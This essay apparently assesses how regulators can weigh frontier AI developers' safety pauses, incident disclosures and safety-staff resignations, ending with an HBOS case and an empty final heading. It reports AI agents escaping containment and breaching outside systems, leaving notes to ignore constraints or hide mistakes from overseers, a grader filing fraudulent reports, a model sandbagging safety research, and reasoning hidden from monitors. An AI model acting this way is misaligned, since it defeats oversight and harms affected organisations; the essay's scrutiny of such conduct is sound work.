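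On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). From 20 September to 1 October it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models altogether, after a research model had gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes this second pause and the rules that followed it:

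- Frontier training runs without live internet access, and OpenAI's strongest models continually test the containment for weaknesses.
- A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.
- The company prepares safety cases, the structured arguments that Schuett and colleagues recommended for regulators.
- A model needs a review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

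The last of these is close to the Future of Life Institute's July recommendation that OpenAI assess the risks of using a model internally before using it widely.

This is the strongest evidence in OpenAI's favour. Eleven days without frontier training is a significant setback for a company in a close race, and a purely opportunistic developer would have been tempted to fix the fault quietly and carry on. But Karnofsky had doubted that companies would slow down by much, and a pause of days to repair a known fault does not show that OpenAI would stop for months over a danger it could not yet fix.

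Some of the new rules are easier to check than others. An outside inspector could issue a halt order and time the response, or look for a live internet connection. Judging whether a safety case is convincing takes much more expertise and access. OpenAI wrote these rules for itself and can rewrite them, so their value as promises will depend on whether OpenAI keeps them the first time they delay an important model.

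Anthropic has also kept some of its newer promises. In February 2026 it set itself the goal of building an internal method for finding ways around its biological and chemical weapons safeguards. The method had to be at least as good as the combined efforts of outsiders competing for rewards. Anthropic had only "moderate confidence" of succeeding by January 2027, but according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it finished on 6 October. This counts for more than keeping a routine promise because it required solving a research problem, though Anthropic both set the goal and judged whether it had been met. In the autumn, Amodei also committed the company to admitting embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with access similar to an employee's, and he reports that they have begun work. This may be the most useful promise, because it could give outsiders evidence about whether Anthropic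 is keeping all the others.

On 30 November Anthropic went further and paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Its policy did not clearly require this. The pause should reduce the risk that the public will misuse a new model. It does less to prevent theft, or dangerous behaviour by a model inside the company, because a developer can keep training and using models it does not release. Amodei still considers stopping development infeasible and undesirable, but he now argues for slowing it down, with legal speed limits on AI that improves AI.

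Amodei hopes to formalise these voluntary steps over time. On 2 December Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4, from July, as its current policy, so the policy did not yet include the release pause, and the company could end the pause without revising the policy.

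## What frontier AI developers disclose, and when

Embedded evaluators, like those Anthropic has begun to admit, can look for problems inside a company. Most other outsiders, including nearly all governments, learn of problems only when the developer reports them or something goes wrong in public. In 2026, developers' models broke into other organisations' computer systems, sent false information to strangers and got around the controls placed on them. The companies could have hidden some of these events, so how they disclosed them is useful evidence of whether a regulator can trust the companies.

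### Four tests of a disclosure

A disclosure gives a regulator good grounds for trust if it is prompt, complete, against the company's interest and open to checking.

A company may report an incident late because it was slow to discover it or slow to disclose it. Slow discovery suggests a lack of ability, since it depends mostly on how well the company monitors its models. The company has much more control over how soon it reports an incident it has discovered, so a long delay at that stage raises doubts about its integrity. The people affected usually need to know before the public does, because they may have a security hole to fix.

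A complete disclosure covers the event, the warnings the company missed, and any similar incidents it knows of. Otherwise a company can mislead people using only true statements, for example by describing in detail the one failure they already know about.

A disclosure that hurts the company is better evidence of honesty than one that does not, since a dishonest developer would rarely volunteer that its newest model had deceived its staff. The admission counts for less if a victim or a journalist was about to reveal the same facts. Outsiders should also be able to check the account, for example against a victim's computer logs.

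### Who found out, and when

The table lists six incidents from 2026, with a dash for details that remain unconfirmed.

| Incident | Date | Who detected it | When the affected party learned | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents fill a German software wiki with messages | From mid-May | Outside researchers; OpenAI had reportedly known for weeks | – | 4 September |
| OpenAI agent breaches an Australian Medicare portal | 19 June | OpenAI, by 12 August | 10 September (email); staff saw it on 11 September | 24 September |
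| OpenAI model spends money from a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet | 26 June | OpenAI, in September | – | October |
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | From 11 July | Hugging Face, within days; OpenAI on 19 July | Within days; learned of OpenAI's role by 21 July | 16 July (attack); 21 July (OpenAI's role) |
| Anthropic model sends a false tip to Philadelphia police | July | Anthropic | About two months later | October |
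| Anthropic models enter real systems in four cybersecurity tests | – | Anthropic disclosed them | – | 30 July to 9 September |

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, itself detected and stopped the July attack days before OpenAI connected it to OpenAI's own testing, KQED reported. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI agent. The company had reported it to law enforcement but did not know whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

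The agents were OpenAI's. They had escaped from an environment meant to isolate them while the company was testing its models' hacking ability with some safeguards removed. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, staff made the connection to Hugging Face on 20 July, and the company had told Hugging Face and the public by 21 July. That was prompt, and the Tom's Hardware headline *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* is a little unfair, because on this account OpenAI did not know of its role for the first nine of those days. But taking nine days to notice that its models were attacking another company reflects badly on OpenAI's monitoring.

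The first announcement was also incomplete. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". It did not mention that one of its teams had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission in late May. The managers who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not realise how significant those messages were, and OpenAI restarted the hacking tests after fixing the faults they had found. OpenAI may not have connected these events by 21 July, but anyone reading the announcement would have thought that its monitoring had worked. A week later it added seven bullet points. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) compared them unfavourably with the victim's account.

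OpenAI's report of 26 August was much better. It included the missed warnings and a timeline starting on 12 May, and the security company CrowdStrike helped validate the findings. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, published a separate investigation of the models' behaviour on the same day.

California and OpenAI still disagree about how OpenAI learned it had lost control. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November, Rob Bonta alleges that, by OpenAI's own account, it found out only when Hugging Face informed it of the attack. In OpenAI's published timeline, its own alert came first and OpenAI notified Hugging Face. Bonta's allegation is unproved, but the two companies' messages from that week should settle the matter.

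### The Medicare portal and the German wiki

In the Australian case, the delay was longer and the admission more voluntary. On 19 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events that followed, using emails the government tabled in parliament. OpenAI had logged the breach by 12 August, 54 days later, after searching billions of past agent runs. It took another 29 days to report the breach, in an email to an address meant for tip-offs from the public.

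The size of the search goes some way to explaining the first delay. The second is harder to excuse, especially as OpenAI published its long report on Hugging Face during those 29 days, while the agency that runs Medicare still knew nothing. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the company had taken "way too long", according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). (Albanese dated the breach to 18 July, but this was probably a slip, since it was still 18 June in California when the agent got in.)

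The Australian government caused some of the later delay. Staff did not see the email for almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office heard nothing for nine days. The email was fairly informative. It described what the model had reached, reported no evidence that it had seen personal records, and offered a briefing. But the government was not confident that it understood what had happened until officials met OpenAI on 22 September.

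In one respect this disclosure is better evidence of honesty than the one about Hugging Face. Australia's security agencies had not noticed the breach, so OpenAI could probably have kept quiet about it. OpenAI reported it to the Australian government anyway, and the government then said it would consider criminal charges.

OpenAI's agents began using a German wiki as a message board in May, after the site had been almost inactive for a decade. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts there and published their findings on 4 September, as reported in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The next day, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* cites a Reuters report that the company had known for weeks and stayed silent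 while it was under pressure over Hugging Face.

OpenAI replied that the behaviour resembled cases it had already shared and that no clear standard existed for reporting such events. That resemblance is a poor reason not to report thousands of posts on somebody else's website, though it might be a reason not to write another research paper. OpenAI admitted the behaviour only after the researchers had published, so the admission is weak evidence of honesty. The researchers could check the facts because the wiki's edit history was public, whereas a company's internal training records would not be.

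### Anthropic's incidents

Anthropic made its first disclosure nine days after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face attack. By 9 September it had reported four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published that month, explains that Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic also judged that the models had behaved badly, because they discounted evidence that the systems were real and recklessly continued. This judgment was against its interest, since a configuration error is much easier to fix than a reckless model.

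Anthropic took longer to disclose a smaller incident. In July its Claude Haiku 4.5 model submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam, so it probably did no harm, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*. Their complaint seems reasonable, because a false lead in a murder case can waste detectives' time or direct suspicion at an innocent person, and only the police could have checked whether anyone had acted on it. Anthropic included the case in a wider report on 9 October about unintended actions on real websites, some run by American government agencies. It also suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

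### Reports published before release

When a developer releases a model, it also publishes a report called a system card, which describes how it tested the model and what it found. No accident has yet forced the developer to investigate, so the report depends heavily on how willing the developer is to look for problems. A system card can also be accurate but misleading, as OpenAI's was for GPT-5.3-Codex.

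A more serious charge came in September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, report the Midas Project's claim that the company had broken SB 53 at least three times that year. In May OpenAI had published its Frontier Governance Framework, the document that the law requires. It committed the company to assessing each new model for four dangers and giving it a risk tier from one to three for each:

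- cyberattacks
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- harmful manipulation
- loss of control over the model

OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. None of the three system cards gave a tier for any of the four dangers.

OpenAI answered that it was "confident" it had complied. It pointed to the evaluations it had published under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach. It said the newer document explained how its practices matched legal requirements. The published evaluations included unfavourable results. OpenAI gave Astra its highest rating for cyber risk, and Fortune (2026) reports that it also disclosed a substantial decline in how much the model's written reasoning reveals about possible misbehaviour.

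But according to the Midas Project, the older framework does not assess loss of control, so OpenAI's answer does not cover the danger its agents had just demonstrated at Hugging Face. The charge is easy to check because OpenAI's promise to assign tiers was specific. OpenAI may have assigned them internally without publishing them. If so, it could quickly show them to California, and the dispute would be over whether it also had to publish them. If it never assigned them, it broke a promise it had written months earlier.

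### Reports that nobody required

The wiki episode pushed OpenAI into reporting more. On 16 September it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six cases. It conceded that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal" (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). In one case, an unreleased version of Astra left notes urging its future self to ignore its normal constraints, and did so 27 times. In another, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote itself notes about concealing mistakes from the person overseeing it.

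By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases. It had no legal duty to reveal the ones that happened entirely inside its training runs, and outsiders could hardly have discovered them, so the reports are good evidence of honesty. They are weaker evidence of speed. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most of the incidents took place in May or June and that OpenAI discovered or disclosed them months later. The newest case is an exception, because it became public within ten days. On 6 October a model that OpenAI uses to grade other models tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings.

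It is much harder to judge whether the 19 published cases are a complete list. Bonta alleges that OpenAI recently admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it refused to give details of every incident it knew of. The two numbers may not be comparable, since one published case covers 27 separate notes. But OpenAI decides what to publish under its own framework, so the public cannot tell whether the remaining incidents are trivial. A company spokesperson replied that OpenAI had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to address the problem and that every major AI lab had identified it (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Neither point explains why the attorney general should not see the full list.

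OpenAI made its most damaging admission on 4 November, in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*. Staff had noticed GPT-6 Astra abandoning solutions that worked and inventing obstacles when they used it for some safety research. OpenAI then gave the model matched coding tasks, described either as safety research or as research on making AI more capable. Astra completed about 10 per cent of the graded items when the work was described as safety research and about 16 per cent when it was described as capabilities research. The earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had shown essentially no gap. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour, and the company did not find the exact cause.

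This was damaging news about OpenAI's main product, and it casts doubt on any safety research the product helped carry out. OpenAI softened it slightly by arguing that an open refusal would have been right for many of the tasks, such as teaching a model to evade monitors. Outsiders can partly check the finding by giving Astra matched tasks of their own. The report also suggests that OpenAI's list of incidents would be incomplete even if the company were perfectly honest, because it can report only what its monitors and staff detect.

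In October, Google admitted a training mistake in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. Developers read the reasoning a model writes before it acts, partly to catch it cheating. In one training run, Google accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to this reasoning. Shortcuts the model openly discussed fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. A company that cared only about appearances could have published the first figure and left out the second. Still, the admission probably harmed Google less than OpenAI's harmed OpenAI, because the results supported Google's existing policy of not penalising what models write in their reasoning. Outsiders cannot easily check the figures without Google's training records.

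### What outside reviewers add

Anthropic publishes risk reports in which it argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. It let METR examine its August 2026 report, including examples it had withheld from the public version. On 20 October METR published its review of the section on misalignment in high-stakes settings. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July, but it judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

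These two judgments are compatible because METR reached Anthropic's conclusion for different reasons. It thought the risk was low mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. A regulator who read METR's reasons would want a new assessment as soon as a much more capable model arrived, while one who read only the conclusion might not seek one for years. METR also doubted that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. A company's report of low risk is only weak evidence if the company would probably have reported the same thing had the risk been higher.

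The withheld examples made METR think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, which a reader of the public report could not have known. Access to these examples let METR test the report's completeness as well as its reasoning. Anthropic deserves credit for giving a critic this access, but the review depended on the company's cooperation, and a company with more to hide could decline to be reviewed.

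METR and Redwood also spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitors its internal agents. They found several ways for an agent to avoid the monitoring, and found that OpenAI was not monitoring any of its reinforcement learning runs when the testing began. This helps explain why the company found so many incidents months late. OpenAI has since extended monitoring to all such runs, so it could report more incidents even if its models behave better.

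### Why open companies look worse than silent ones

A simple count of published incidents makes the companies that look hardest for problems and publish most appear worst. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection of cases in which AI agents misbehaved, includes 24 from public documents. Of these, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. The lack of incidents from other developers does not show that their models behave perfectly.

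If N is the number of incidents a company has, d the share it detects and s the share of those it publishes, then the number the public sees is

N × d × s.

Suppose one company is open and another is quiet, with the following invented figures.

| | Open company | Quiet company |
|---|---|---|
| Actual incidents | 24 | 60 |
| Share detected | 75% | 20% |
| Detected incidents | 18 | 12 |
| Share published | 100% | 25% |
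| Published incidents | 18 | 3 |

In the published numbers, the open company appears six times worse, although it had fewer than half as many incidents. A regulator who reacted to those numbers would teach both companies to look less carefully for incidents and disclose less. Other developers may already be learning this from Bonta's lawsuit against OpenAI, which cites OpenAI's own report that its agents had disabled monitoring.

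To correct for this, a regulator has to estimate d and s. It could estimate d, the detection rate, by staging harmless incidents inside each company without warning the monitoring team, much as METR and Redwood probed OpenAI's system. It could estimate s, the share of detected incidents that are published, by comparing the company's internal log with what it has published. If the quiet company caught 8 of 40 staged incidents and had published 3 of the 12 real ones in its log, the regulator would estimate d at 0.20 and s at 0.25, and the total number of incidents at 12/0.20, or 60.

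With only forty staged incidents, the estimates are rough. The quiet company's true total could plausibly be between about 34 and 130, and the open company's between about 21 and 31 if it caught 30 of the 40. These ranges don't overlap, so the quiet company still comes out worse. The method would be less reliable if the staged incidents were much easier to spot than real ones. A fair comparison also has to account for how much each company uses its agents.

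Until a regulator has such figures, it should treat a silent company's record as unknown, not clean. It could ask every developer the same questions, using the same definition of an incident, and reserve its heaviest penalties for concealment. Some companies would report more if they could do so in confidence, as airline staff do. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* contains two cases that companies shared anonymously.

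Current law gives regulators little help with this. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune that American transparency laws would not cover events like those on the German wiki, and suggested expanding them. A 15-day deadline running from discovery, like the one SB 53 sets for critical incidents, would have required OpenAI to notify Australia by 27 August at the latest. But the deadline would not have applied to a company that never searched its old records, so a reporting deadline needs to be paired with a requirement to search them.

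## What departures of AI safety staff show

Employees of an AI developer may know about incidents that the company has not published or has never looked for. They also see how managers react when a safety test could delay a product, which no system card records. They seldom speak freely while they work there, because they owe the company confidentiality and often own shares in it. When one of them resigns in protest, a regulator can learn something it could not easily find out otherwise.

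A protest is more believable when the person making it risks losing money by leaving. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024, saying he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly around the time of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work. He refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, and was prepared to lose shares worth about 85 per cent of his family's wealth as a result. Few people would do that for a view they did not hold, though a sincere person can still misjudge a company.

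### Why a resignation is hard to read

People change jobs often in a growing industry. OpenAI's Brad Lightcap left in August 2026 to "start something new", which Forlini (2026) described as the latest in a string of executive departures. Half of xAI's founders had left by February, and Tech Brew (2026) noted that turnover at big technology firms isn't unusual.

Staff who leave satisfied also rarely write publicly about why they left, so the public hears mostly from the dissatisfied. Suppose each member of a safety team, even at a well-run company, has an independent 2 per cent chance of resigning in public protest in a given year. The chance of at least one such resignation that year is then 33 per cent at a company with 20 safety staff, 98 per cent at a company with 200, and zero at a company with none.

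Some of the staff who leave object to anyone developing advanced AI, so their departures are little evidence of whether their employer is honest. A company that recruits people because they worry about AI should expect some of them to leave over that worry.

The table shows how much these differences could matter to a supervisor who starts out 80 per cent confident that a company is careful about safety. The chances are invented, and each covers a single year.

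| Event | Chance at a careful company | Chance at a careless company | Confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A safety researcher leaves without complaint | 80% | 90% | 78% |
| A leaver warns that AI in general is too dangerous | 20% | 25% | 76% |
| A leaver accuses the company of neglecting safety | 10% | 30% | 57% |
| A leaver describes a specific breach that records could confirm | 1% | 10% | 29% |

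### OpenAI's alignment team

In 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems much more capable than people, and publicly pledged 20 per cent of its computing resources to it. Lawfare notes that this was a significant promise because computing power is the company's main expense. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team almost at once. Leike wrote that it had been "struggling for compute". Fortune (2024) reported that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities for some time and thought safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

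Leike's complaint was about priorities, but it also raises a question of honesty, because OpenAI had made its pledge in public. He gave no figures, and a team can be short of computing power even if it receives everything its employer promised. But OpenAI must know how much computing power the team received, so a regulator can learn from his complaint which records to request.

Lawfare's conclusion that OpenAI was no longer taking catastrophic risk seriously goes further than the departures justify, at least in Sutskever's case. He had helped remove Sam Altman as chief executive in 2023 and lost his board seat when Altman returned, so he may have left because he had lost a power struggle. Leike's case is clearer. He went to Anthropic, as did OpenAI's co-founder John Schulman that August, according to Fortune (2024). Someone who thought all frontier development was reckless would be unlikely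 to join another frontier developer, so Leike's objection was probably to OpenAI in particular. The move also gave him an interest in a competitor's success.

Other departing staff had reason to keep quiet. OpenAI's exit documents reportedly included promises not to disparage the company and could put their equity at risk (Longterm Wiki, summarising a Vox investigation). After a public backlash, Altman acknowledged the problem and promised to revise the agreements, and OpenAI dropped the ban on criticism.

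Such agreements make silence almost useless as evidence that a company is careful. With the figures in the table, a year in which nobody accuses the company of neglecting safety should raise the supervisor's confidence that it is careful from 80 to 84 per cent. If exit agreements silence nine out of ten people who would have spoken, the increase is less than half a percentage point. An accusation is still as strong evidence as before, because the agreements reduce accusations by the same proportion at careful and careless companies.

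### How many departures would be unusual

*Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported Kokotajlo's estimate that nearly half of OpenAI's AGI safety staff had left by August 2024. Kokotajlo is a critic of the company, and what his figure shows also depends on how many of those people would have left anyway.

Suppose the group had 30 members and 14 left within a year. If 15 per cent of such researchers leave in an ordinary year, the chance of losing 14 or more is roughly 1 in 26,000. If 30 per cent leave, the chance is about 1 in 25. Both figures hold only if people decide independently, which is doubtful in a group where two respected leaders have just resigned. If one departure makes others more likely, losing this many people is less surprising, and a regulator can infer less from it.

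A regulator could not work out that ordinary rate from Kokotajlo's estimate. It would need to know how many safety staff each developer had at the start of the year, and how many joined, resigned and lost their jobs during the year. It would also need the same figures for other researchers, and some idea of how senior the leavers were and where they went. If departures rose sharply among senior safety staff but not among other researchers, a busy job market would be a poor explanation. Companies already hold most of this information in their personnel records and could report it without naming anyone.

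### February and March 2026

Several departures became public within a few days in February 2026. Mrinank Sharma, who had led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team since early 2025, told colleagues in a letter that the world was "in peril" from "a whole series of interconnected crises", one of which was AI. He wanted work closer to his values. Sharma had developed defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism and written one of the first AI safety cases, so he could have told a regulator a great deal about Anthropic's safeguards. The letter hinted at tensions inside the company, but it is mostly about the state of the world, and Landymore called it "painfully devoid of specifics". The letter alone gives a supervisor little reason to trust Anthropic less, though the hints would be a good reason to question Sharma in private.

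One researcher resigned from OpenAI over "deep reservations" about the company's advertising strategy, according to CNN (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had also fired a senior safety executive, Ryan Beiermeister, who had opposed a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT. OpenAI accused her of discriminating against a male employee and said her dismissal was unrelated to any issue she had raised at work. Beiermeister called the discrimination allegation "absolutely false".

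Outsiders can't tell who is right about why OpenAI dismissed Beiermeister. A regulator could learn more by checking whether the discrimination complaint came before her objection to the product, and how OpenAI had treated other managers who faced similar complaints. If OpenAI used the complaint as a pretext, the dismissal would be evidence about the company's honesty; otherwise, it is not evidence about safety.

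In March 2026, Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior member of OpenAI's robotics team, resigned on "principle" over how the company had moved forward with a partnership with the US Department of Defense (Michigan Public, *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal*, 2026). She did not work on safety, but her resignation is relevant to a regulator that relies on the company's judgment because it concerned how OpenAI made an important decision.

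### Jacob Coxon and the colleagues who stayed

Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September in a post on X that reached more than 100 million views overnight. He accused Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, of "gambling with our lives". According to Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI's staff had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He said Anthropic's staff understood the dangers but were "locked in a race to get there first". He also urged other employees to rethink their work, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026).

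Coxon's criticism of Anthropic was probably sincere. He left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, and told Axios he therefore had nothing to gain from raising the company's valuation. He also criticised OpenAI, even though he still owned shares in it, and he left the industry altogether.

It is less certain how much Coxon knew. He had been at Anthropic for only four months and did not work on safety. He worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model first learns from huge amounts of data. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) calls him a whistleblower but reports that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors. He feared that it would, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners."

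His complaint was therefore mainly about the industry. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* stresses that he did not call either company's safety work fake. He thought it was inadequate given the pressure the companies were under, and that private companies should not decide alone whether to build such systems. This is an argument for legislators to consider, and it gives a supervisor hardly any reason to trust Anthropic less than another developer. Fortune (2026) complained that posts like his leave the public anxious and unsure what to do next.

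Two senior colleagues gave more informative replies. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was "correct" that people at the company believe AI could kill everyone, and put the chance of that above 10 per cent within a decade. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic research team, wrote in a personal capacity that researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". He also said that more senior employees were more concerned.

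Hubinger and Marks had not left Anthropic, so nobody can dismiss them as the dissatisfied few who quit. They also criticised the state of their own work while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. They agreed with Coxon that the danger was real and that no reliable solution existed, which concerns competence across the field, but they did not endorse everything Coxon wrote. Hubinger said Anthropic was trying its best, which is hard to reconcile with Coxon's charge that neither company was acting responsibly.

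Others had also expressed their fears before. A 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts had found that the typical machine learning researcher put the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe outcome from AI at 5 per cent. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers had signed a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development. A regulator that knew this would have learned little from Hubinger's estimate of 10 per cent. It would have learned more from the statement that Anthropic lacked a plan, because it could ask the company to confirm or correct that statement.

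Anthropic had issued no corporate response when The Next Web wrote about the resignation, and neither company immediately answered the Associated Press, according to ABC7's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Senior staff at least felt able to speak publicly against their employer's interests, which counts slightly in Anthropic's favour.

### David Robinson and three dismissals

David Robinson explained his resignation from OpenAI in an essay for The Atlantic in early October. He had led the company's transparency work, and his team wrote the public documents on its models' capabilities and risks. He wrote that the company had "thrived by trial and error" but that the stakes of failure were growing with the technology, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026). He cited OpenAI's failure to stop its AI from going rogue during testing.

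*OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes David Robinson as saying that his former colleagues "try to make good choices", but that OpenAI was sprinting from one launch to the next and "failing to achieve the level of care" he thought necessary. He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, with their "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" (Chen, 2026, *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*). A week later he told NPR that the "culture is broken" at OpenAI (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*).

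These criticisms concern competence and priorities. Robinson's team wrote OpenAI's public account of its models, so he was unusually well placed to notice if the company had misled the public about them. A regulator should ask him whether managers ever removed or softened a finding. If he said no, his answer would be better evidence of OpenAI's honesty than the company's own statements.

Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* explains that he is not a programmer and was sceptical of predictions of catastrophe when he joined OpenAI in 2023. After three years there, he could no longer rule them out. His concern therefore seems to come at least partly from what he saw at the company, although people who spend years at a company also absorb its assumptions.

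OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring. It also said it was ensuring that its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. In saying this, OpenAI accepted much of the diagnosis. In the same week it cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had failed OpenAI's own safety tests, which a company that cared only about its next launch would not have done. But Robinson's complaint was about preventing failures through slow planning, and cancelling a launch after a model fails its tests does not address that.

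Also that week, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026). OpenAI said the researchers had violated its rules on handling sensitive information, according to *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (CBS News, 2026).

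A developer has good reasons to protect some secrets, such as model weights or ways around its safeguards, but it might also want to hide an embarrassing test result. A supervisor would need to know what the three employees OpenAI fired had shared, and whether they had first tried to raise it inside the company. Even if OpenAI was right to fire them, their former colleagues will probably be more careful about whom they talk to, so a regulator can infer less from their silence.

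### Paul Moore and HBOS

The FSA had to interpret a similar departure in 2004, when Paul Moore left HBOS, a large British bank. As head of group regulatory risk, he had overseen executives' compliance with the FSA's rules. According to StrategicRISK's *A senior risk officer warned that the bank was moving too fast*, he later told Parliament that he had known the bank was "going too fast" and had told its board to slow down. He compared himself to a man in a rowing boat trying to slow an oil tanker.

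On 8 November 2004 HBOS told Moore he would have to leave. The bank presented this as part of a restructuring, while Moore maintained that the chief executive, James Crosby, had fired him for challenging the bank's strategy. Moore argued in The Herald that HBOS could not have made his job redundant because the regulator required banks to have it. That requirement meant HBOS needed somebody in the post, but not necessarily Moore.

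Moore took his concerns to the FSA, which described its response in a statement (Financial Services Authority, 2009). He had said that HBOS's new group risk director lacked integrity and experience in risk management, and had made wider allegations about the bank's risk controls. The FSA suspended its decision on whether to approve the director. HBOS's audit committee then hired KPMG, the bank's own auditor, which spent about 80 hours interviewing 28 people, including Moore. KPMG did not think the evidence suggested that the director was unfit, and found no sign that HBOS had dismissed Moore for doing his job too robustly. The FSA met Moore separately, discussed the report with KPMG and approved the director.

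KPMG's inquiry was serious but narrow. It did not examine HBOS's risk controls as a whole, which mattered far more than who held one job. KPMG also worked for the bank it was investigating, although the FSA had checked the skill and independence of the people involved.

The FSA had its own reasons to investigate further. In 2002 it found that HBOS needed stronger controls and used its legal powers to commission a report on them from another accounting firm, PwC. In November 2004 HBOS told the head of one of its risk teams to leave, and he was saying that the bank had punished him for trying to use his influence. The next month, the FSA recorded that HBOS had made good progress but that its risk staff still needed more influence over the business. The FSA could have ordered a second report to find out whether those staff could stop a bad decision. Instead it kept monitoring the bank, and in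 June 2006 it warned HBOS that its growth strategy posed risks to the whole group.

Lloyds rescued HBOS in an emergency takeover in the autumn of 2008, and the combined bank received £17 billion of public money, according to The Independent. Crosby was deputy chairman of the FSA when Moore's evidence became public in February 2009. *Crosby resigns from FSA following HBOS allegations* reports that he resigned the day after the parliamentary hearing. The FSA still insisted that it had investigated Moore's allegations properly, but its connection with Crosby made that harder to believe.

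Moore later told the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards that executives had threatened and sworn at colleagues examining the bank's risks, as described in News Sniffer's *HBOS executives 'threatened' colleagues who questioned risk-taking*. In its April 2013 report, the commission blamed the failure chiefly on Crosby, his successor and the bank's chairman, and judged the FSA's supervision thoroughly inadequate. It also found that successive group risk directors had lacked risk management experience, which was part of what Moore had told the FSA.

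These findings support Moore's warnings but do not settle why HBOS dismissed him. It is easy to judge the FSA by hindsight, because Moore wrote his most quotable criticisms after the bank had failed. In 2004 he might have looked like a disappointed man attacking his replacement. Even so, the FSA only needed to see that his complaint matched a weakness it had already found, and to check that weakness using people HBOS did not employ. It could do both without deciding whether he was right about the bank's future.

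### When a supervisor should think again

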